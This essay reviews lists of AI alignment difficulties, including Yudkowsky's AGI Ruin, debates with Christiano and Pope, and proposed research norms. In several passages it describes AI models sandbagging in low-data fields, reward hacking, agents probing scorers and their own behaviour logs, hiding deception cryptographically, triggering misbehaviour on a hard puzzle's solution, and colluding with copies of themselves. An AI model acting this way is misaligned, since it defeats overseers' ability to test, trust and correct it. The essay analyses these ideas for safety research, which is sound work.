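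Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments beforehand. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. The charge is unfair, because Yudkowsky also rejects the second claim, in item 3 of *AGI Ruin*. Their actual disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still apply to dangerous ones.

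Yudkowsky answered in a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. He doesn't think people can solve the problems by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that good behaviour carries over. He doesn't expect to solve them on paper either, and wants humanity to "back off and augment" its own intelligence first. The reviewer argues more moderately that experiments are most valuable when a good theory can explain the results, and that nobody has such a theory of deep learning.

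Christiano also doubts that AIs will hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to act, because developers keep training them to do impressive things and would select against any that held back. The reviewer replies that this depends on the task. An AI trained in a field with plenty of data could still fail on purpose in a field with little data, where developers can't tell what it can do. This is a real exception, and alignment research may well be one of those fields.

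### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, published a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky in 2023. Several of his objections also apply directly to the list.

Pope attacks the comparison with human evolution and contraception that Yudkowsky uses to support items 15, 16 and 21 of *AGI Ruin*. Pope points out that evolution acted on the genome, which sets up how a person learns, and couldn't directly shape what each person went on to learn. Training changes the contents of an AI's network directly. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them care about it, whereas an AI reads about human values throughout its training. And modern people grew up in the modern environment, so they are more like a new model trained on new data than an existing model moved to a new environment.

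This is a strong objection to treating evolution as a close model of AI training. Christiano, who makes a related objection, prefers the comparison with animal breeding and thinks that people who bred humans for friendliness would probably succeed, at least within the present range of human behaviour. The reviewer answers that the people being bred might learn to game the breeders' tests, and that researchers don't understand training well enough to steer it as they would like. Item 16 also has support that doesn't come from evolution. The agent that ran past the coin in a video game was a single trained system that kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal.

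Pope argues that people like ice cream, another of Yudkowsky's examples, because eating it activates their reward circuits. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", which he concedes isn't easy. A reader asked what would happen if somebody rewarded bad actions on purpose, but rewarding them by accident is already a problem. OpenAI invests heavily in finding and patching reward hacks, yet it still reinforced complex cheating. The incident supports Pope's explanation of how bad habits form but makes his remedy look much harder to apply.

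Pope also rejects the comparison with computer security, where any small gap is fatal because attackers look for it. In his view, nobody acts as an attacker while a developer is shaping a model's values, so a method that works 99% of the time is close to a solution. But the agents of July 2026 searched for weaknesses in the scorer and in the records of their own behaviour. Pope could reply that developers should avoid creating such agents, which was his position in 2023, but security is the better comparison for a developer who has already created them.

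Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misunderstood him about sharp capability gains. Pope had pointed out that models get smarter during training, but Yudkowsky had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter while people are using it, and that a system that did might improve very quickly. Pope accepted the correction but kept his conclusion, because developers can already build systems that learn while in use, and this hasn't produced enormous gains.

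Their last dispute is about what to conclude from finding a mistake. Yudkowsky says that an engineer's mistake about a new rocket is unlikely to make it fly twice as high, and the reviewer agrees that unknowns make it harder to hit a narrow target. Pope answers that Yudkowsky is more like an outsider giving reasons why the rocket will explode, so an error in those reasons should make people more hopeful. Pope is right about items that turn out to be false, since the problem is then easier than the list suggested, but Yudkowsky is right about serious problems missing from the list, since the problem is then harder.

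## How the purposes conflict with one another and with accuracy

An author's choice of items depends partly on what the list is for, and a choice that suits one use can spoil the list for another. The table below illustrates this by showing which three of six candidate difficulties belong on a short list for each use. The judgements are rough and apply to late 2026. "Complexity of human values" is the claim that what people care about has no short description that a programmer could write down.

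| Item | Starting early | Research agenda | Teaching | Vocabulary | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | No: weak systems already show it | Yes: researchers can measure it | Yes: beginners can practise spotting it | Yes: the name saves a long explanation | Yes: there are real incidents |
| Distributional shift | No: weak systems show this too | Yes: tests for it exist | No: general machine learning courses cover it | Yes: most researchers know the term | No: it sounds like an ordinary bug |
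| Deceptive behaviour | Yes: good test results may not rule it out | Yes: benchmarks now exist | Yes: it defeats many beginners' proposals | No: the everyday word will do | Yes: everybody understands lying |
| Complexity of human values | No: it isn't a problem that appears late | No: nobody could tell when it was solved | Yes: it explains why nobody can just write down the right goal | Yes: people otherwise confuse it with moral disagreement | No: it sounds like philosophy |
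| Agents that reason about themselves | Yes: the theory could take many years | No: there is little to test yet | No: it takes too much background | No: few people need the term | No: it is too abstract |
| Only one critical attempt | Yes: nobody could learn from the failure | No: it is a condition, so nobody can solve it | No: it gives students little to practise | No: a plain sentence will do | Yes: it answers "we'll fix it when we get there" |

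No two of the five lists are the same. Pairs of lists share 1.5 items on average, as they would if each list were three of the six items picked at random. The lists for starting early and for vocabulary share no items, so no item is on all five lists.

The result also depends on the date. Researchers couldn't run experiments on deception in 2016, so an agenda from that year would have needed a different third item. It might have been human values, since Amodei and colleagues mention research in which an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals. If so, the agenda would have shared no items with the list for starting early.

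### Workable items and forbidding ones

The main argument for starting alignment work early is that some problems will stay hidden until later. A problem that researchers can already study is a poor example of these, so the more workable an item is, the less it supports the argument. But the most difficult items give researchers nothing to work on now.

Item 10 of *AGI Ruin* shows why it is hard to satisfy both uses. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't let a system do lethal things and then correct it, so they have to train it at a level of capability where its mistakes are harmless. Its good behaviour must then carry over to conditions where mistakes are fatal. Item 11 adds that the training tasks must also be easy to repeat, because developers can't make a thousand failed attempts at an enormous real-world task. Any experiment that is ready today uses repeatable tasks where mistakes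 are harmless, so someone could finish every experiment on the 2016 list without learning whether the results carry over to enormous tasks where mistakes are fatal.

Amodei and colleagues make a different case for urgency. They point to three trends that should make accidents worse: more use of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. A speech system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, but people may be unable to correct a system that controls an industrial process. These trends are a reason to start before the problems become severe, though a weaker reason than a hidden fault would be, because people can see these problems getting worse.

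The two uses conflict only partly. A list gives no reason to start alignment work now if nobody can make progress on any of its items, however frightening they are. The case for starting early therefore needs at least a few workable items, or a way to make intractable problems workable, such as deliberately producing them in weak systems.

### Short courses and full coverage

Beginners have limited time, so each problem a teacher adds to a list leaves less time for the others. A teacher therefore keeps the problems that explain the most, while someone who wants good coverage also includes obscure ones.

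This disagreement came up when Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, named the five difficulties missing from *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky had asked for them, with "bonus points" for any that he hadn't invented himself. The five were:

- Developers can search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to, but this can never guarantee that it isn't deceptive. Some puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, so a model could wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to one that its developers can't solve.
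- Verifying a model's safety requires access to its training process, because the model might have influenced its own training in order to hide its deception with cryptography.
- Nobody can use tools for reading models to select for a given behaviour in general. Hubinger cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given interesting behavioural property.
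- Developers might favour models with some property, such as speed, but an algorithm that the model itself searches for may not share it.
- A model that cares only about its next step can still deceive people, for example by cooperating with other versions of itself.

Yudkowsky replied that Hubinger should turn this into a post and keep going as long as he could. Yudkowsky had tried to list difficulties that were more central, but he also saw a use for a hundred noncentral ones. He was therefore defending a short list for one purpose while asking for a long list for another.

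A third commenter said that people disagree about which problems are central, and quoted Hubinger's remark that every overview involves tradeoffs that depend on what its author thinks is important. Another saw a common theme in Hubinger's five difficulties, that nobody can control all possible computation with universal rules. If that's right, the difficulties are less independent than they look, and a teacher could perhaps cover most of them with one good example.

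Covering a hundred noncentral difficulties at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, more than half of BlueDot's 30-hour course. Ten minutes may also be too little. For example, one reader objected to the point about cryptography, arguing that an ideal inspector could find the key and read the hidden content, but then worked out a reply. If such a tool existed, an AI could run it on itself and use encryption only when the tool reported that it wasn't using any. This argument shows that no tool can work on every possible AI, but not that a particular tool would fail on a particular model.

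A short list can also omit the qualifications that make its items true. Hubinger noted that Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from checking whether a model's internal mechanism has a property that *implies* good behaviour. If a teacher shortened his point to "interpretability can't verify behaviour" to save time, students would be taught something false.

### Stable terms and revision

A list becomes harder to correct when people use it as a shared reference. People can refer to "item 14" only if everyone has the same version of it, and when an author rewrites an item, older comments and ratings may no longer apply.

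Rewording a list item to make it clearer can make earlier ratings of it less useful. In 2026, LessWrong readers were still arguing about what *AGI Ruin* means. Item 4 begins by saying that people can't simply decide not to build AGI. One reader defended it by quoting the rest of the item, where Yudkowsky says that restraint by powerful actors would delay the deadline but not remove it. A clearer first sentence might have prevented the argument, but members of DeepMind's alignment team had already rated the item in 2022, and their ratings might not apply to the new wording.

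The reader also thought item 32, which argues that imitating people's words probably can't produce a powerful system, was a response to a research approach that was more popular when Yudkowsky wrote it. Language models no longer learn purely by imitation, so someone reading the item for the first time today could easily think Yudkowsky had misjudged them, when he may have been answering a proposal that hardly anyone makes any more.

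Revision has drawbacks too. The writer whose reassessment started the 2026 discussion agreed to delete a section on item 19 after conceding that it argued against a strawman. The deletion presumably made the reassessment more accurate, but new readers wouldn't find the passage that several replies were about.

The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" are harder to revise than an item on a list, because no single author controls them. Hubinger had doubts about the terms within two years of introducing them, but by then other people were using the terms to organise their research.

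### What the audience accepts and what the authors think matters

An author who wants to persuade outsiders has a reason to choose items they will accept, which may not be the ones the author thinks matter most. A list for people who are already convinced can leave out arguments that outsiders would want to see. One commenter complained that *AGI Ruin* assumes an AGI would try to kill everyone, and wanted at least a link to the argument at the start. Yudkowsky had left it out because he assumed readers knew it. Someone who had first heard of instrumental convergence that day replied that this was reasonable, since removing anyone who might interfere was one of the first strategies they had thought of, but other outsiders may still need the argument.

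Another commenter thought the focus on superintelligence, "while literally true, is bad for AI outreach". They found it more convincing to say that people could lose even to AIs of fairly ordinary intelligence, because AIs would be much better at coordinating. This argument is easier to accept, but a reply in the same discussion pointed out that early AIs may not be able to share their thoughts directly unless developers make an effort to allow it.

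Tone can create a similar conflict, because a harsh passage might shock some outsiders into action but also drive away researchers who would have worked on the agenda. One critic thought most of *AGI Ruin* was good, but that insulting people who might help solve the problem was counterproductive. Yudkowsky answered that he had spent years being more polite, and that people would "nod along and go on living their lives". Some readers supported him, and one said that alignment's advocates had achieved too little because they avoided confrontation. Neither side had data on how many people the harsh tone motivated or drove away.

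The sharpest dispute was over the survey in which Gates and Burns asked machine learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. The researchers' favourite was a series that barely mentioned alignment. One commenter concluded that the researchers objected more to the content of the other pieces than to their presentation. If so, better writing wouldn't help much, and campaigners would have to choose between material that researchers like and material that covers alignment.

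A commenter named Kaj suggested that the popular material could still be useful. If researchers start from ideas that fit their existing views, they may think through the implications themselves and be more open to arguments about existential risk a year later. Another commenter found this frightening, arguing that a technique that works equally well for true and false conclusions gives nobody a reason to trust the result and should be discarded.

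Kaj replied that he had never suggested saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for sceptics to introduce their own case to him in the same way. He expected the most truthful arguments to win if everyone did this. He also thought it more ethical to draw people's attention to a topic than to push them towards a conclusion, because they might think about it and find that he was wrong. Another person agreed that optimising tone, timing and length was fine as long as the message was honest.

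Kaj is right that a gradual introduction can be honest, but the critic has identified a problem that arises even when nobody lies. Suppose a group tests ten sound arguments and ten unsound ones on an audience and keeps those that persuade it. If 20% of the sound arguments and 30% of the unsound ones are persuasive, the group keeps two sound arguments and three unsound ones. The share of sound arguments falls from 50% to 40%, even if everyone in the group believes all five. These numbers are invented, but people in the AI Impacts poll found an argument about music production more compelling than most of the arguments about risk, which gives some reason to worry.

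The group would do better to check the arguments before testing them. If careful reviewers first removed eight of the unsound arguments and, by mistake, one of the sound ones, the group could expect 75% of the arguments it kept to be sound. Even then, the final list would contain the most persuasive truths, which may not be the most important.

### Incentives to keep an item or an example

The uses can also make a list less accurate over time. Three such effects seem plausible, though the evidence for them is thin.

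Solved problems may stay on a list because removing them would weaken the case for concern, but this is conjecture. Old lists do contain old items, but mostly because people rarely revise what they published years ago, and no author appears to have admitted keeping an item for its effect on readers. A researcher could test the idea by comparing lists that have gone through several editions, some written for campaigns and others for researchers. If campaigners were slower to remove problems that both groups considered solved, that would be fairly good evidence for it.

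Funding for a listed problem may also attract existing work under a new name, which would make the problem look more active than it is. This is plausible, but it is still conjecture about alignment lists. Comparing applicants' descriptions of their projects before and after a funder published its priorities would show how much had changed besides the titles.

The third is that vivid examples outlast better ones, which is partly documented. One case is the example of an AI that burns all the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky explains in item 6 of *AGI Ruin* that every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of policies people are willing to discuss. He chose burning GPUs as his example because it slightly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be, so he can truthfully tell a shocked listener that he isn't proposing it. One reader who discussed the list in 2026 still called it a "classic example".

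There is direct evidence that an author chose an example partly because of how people would react, and that the example lasted at least four years. It may still be a good example, and nobody has shown that it displaced a better one.

### When one item serves several purposes

Someone could reply that these conflicts are exaggerated, because a good item often serves several purposes at once. For example, anyone can understand a robot knocking over a vase, and a teacher can ask students how to prevent it. They soon find that the obvious solutions fail.

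Amodei and colleagues discuss one such solution, which is to compare what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The difference should be the robot's own effect. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. A researcher could instead use a safe but inefficient way of doing the task as the baseline, then look for improvements. A writer can therefore use the same example to explain the problem to an outsider, teach a student why it is hard and give a researcher something to try.

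Workable problems may also be the best way to persuade researchers. Gates and Burns concluded from their survey that the field needed more collections of problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately. Amodei and colleagues had written such a collection six years earlier. They began by saying that AI was likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial, which probably reassured machine learning researchers. A researcher who joins the field to work on a workable problem may later take the harder ones seriously.

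This is a good reply for some items. In the table above, reward hacking and deception are each useful for four of the five purposes. But the table also suggests that if everyone shared one short list, those two would always be on it, while agents that reason about themselves, which suit only one purpose, would probably never be. Leaving that problem out might be right if it turned out to be unimportant, but if it turned out to be serious, few people would have heard of it, because it had been left out for suiting too few purposes, regardless of how serious it was.

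### Separate lists, dates and retirement

The simplest remedy is to write a separate list for each use. A course could then leave out advanced problems without implying that they don't exist. But the lists could become inconsistent, or outsiders could discover that researchers tell one another something more alarming than they tell the public. It would be better to keep one long public list, mark which uses each item suits, and draw the short lists from it. Readers could then check what a short list had left out. Maintaining the long list would be tedious, though, and would earn little credit.

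Stating a list's purpose and date takes almost no effort. Readers would know which objections and technology the author had in mind, and historians would not have to guess a page's age from its identifier. But this helps only people who pay attention to the purpose and date. Yudkowsky stated his purpose in *AGI Ruin*, and the list still ended up in guides for newcomers.

A rule for retiring items would help with solved problems, but it has a particular danger in alignment. Item 12 of *AGI Ruin* warns that a problem may come back after a first patch has suppressed it. Suppose that researchers think a fix has an even chance of being fully general, and that a fix that isn't general has a 10% chance of failing in each new generation of models. A fix of the second kind would survive three generations 73% of the time. After three generations without a failure, the chance that the fix is general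 has therefore risen only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73) = 58%.

Deleting the item at that point would be reckless. A maintainer could instead move it to a separate section and record both the fix and what would bring the item back, such as a new training method or a much more capable model. It would also help if someone other than the author made the decision, because authors may be attached to their items or receive funding to work on them.

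### Norms for alignment research

In July 2026, Navaie proposed eight norms for alignment research. Seven cover openness, full reporting, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent verification, well-maintained data and code, deliberate attempts to break results, and a record of what remains uncertain. He describes the eighth in his initial table as mainly separating speculation from fact, but in his scoring rubric as telling decision-makers when they can rely on a claim and when to reconsider it.

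The norms apply to research claims, but they could be adapted to lists. The most useful one for this purpose is the uncertainty register, which records a claim's assumptions, what nobody knows yet and what would show that the claim was wrong. For the warning in item 14 that fixes from toy settings will fail later, an entry might say:

- Assumption: superintelligent systems differ from test systems in ways that matter to the fix.
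- Unknown: how well fixes carry over from one generation to the next.
- Evidence against: fixes made in weak models keep working in much stronger ones.
- Next review: when a developer releases a much more capable model.

This would take an author perhaps ten minutes and make it much easier to tell whether an item was out of date. It could also make a list less persuasive, because readers would see its weakest assumptions beside its conclusions.

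The requirements in the proposal become stricter as more depends on a claim. For exploratory work, which would presumably include most difficulty lists, Navaie asks people to label conjectures, keep a simple register and disclose conflicts of interest. Empirical claims that steer research agendas also need a plan or analysis fixed in advance, full reporting of negative results and enough material for others to repeat the work. Claims that justify a decision about deployment or governance must meet all eight norms, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information.

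This proposal fits the five uses quite well, because the same item could face light requirements in a forum post and strict ones when an official cites it in support of a law. But it causes trouble for context change problems, since nobody can independently replicate the behaviour of a superintelligence that doesn't exist. If officials acted only when the strictest requirements were met, they would ignore a problem precisely because it was still hidden. They could avoid this by applying the requirements to claims that a system is safe, and accepting weaker evidence as a reason for precautions. That would fit the proposal's aims, as Navaie puts the burden of proof on people who claim safety.

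The evidence that the norms would help is preliminary. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on each norm, and a second person scored three of them. They agreed on 83% of the 24 scores they both gave. Every group of papers averaged zero on uncertainty accounting, so a register would at least be a change from current practice. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group, but his table shows scores between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. He presents the exercise as a test of whether people can use the scoring system. To find out whether the norms improve research, he wants to compare projects that adopt them with similar projects that don't.

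The proposal also addresses gaming, since people could fill a register with harmless uncertainties and leave out the ones that matter. Random checks would catch some of this, and so would a public place to report errors, where anyone could see whether the author had answered. Public error reports would suit difficulty lists particularly well, because readers already post corrections, but these are easy to miss among hundreds of other comments.

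Getting laboratories to adopt the norms may be the harder problem. A laboratory that follows them alone does extra work that its competitors don't, so Navaie wants conferences, funders and regulators to require the norms. Conferences have little influence over lists published on forums. But a funder could ask for a register before using a list to choose its grants, and could refuse to fund an item until someone had written down what would count as evidence against it.
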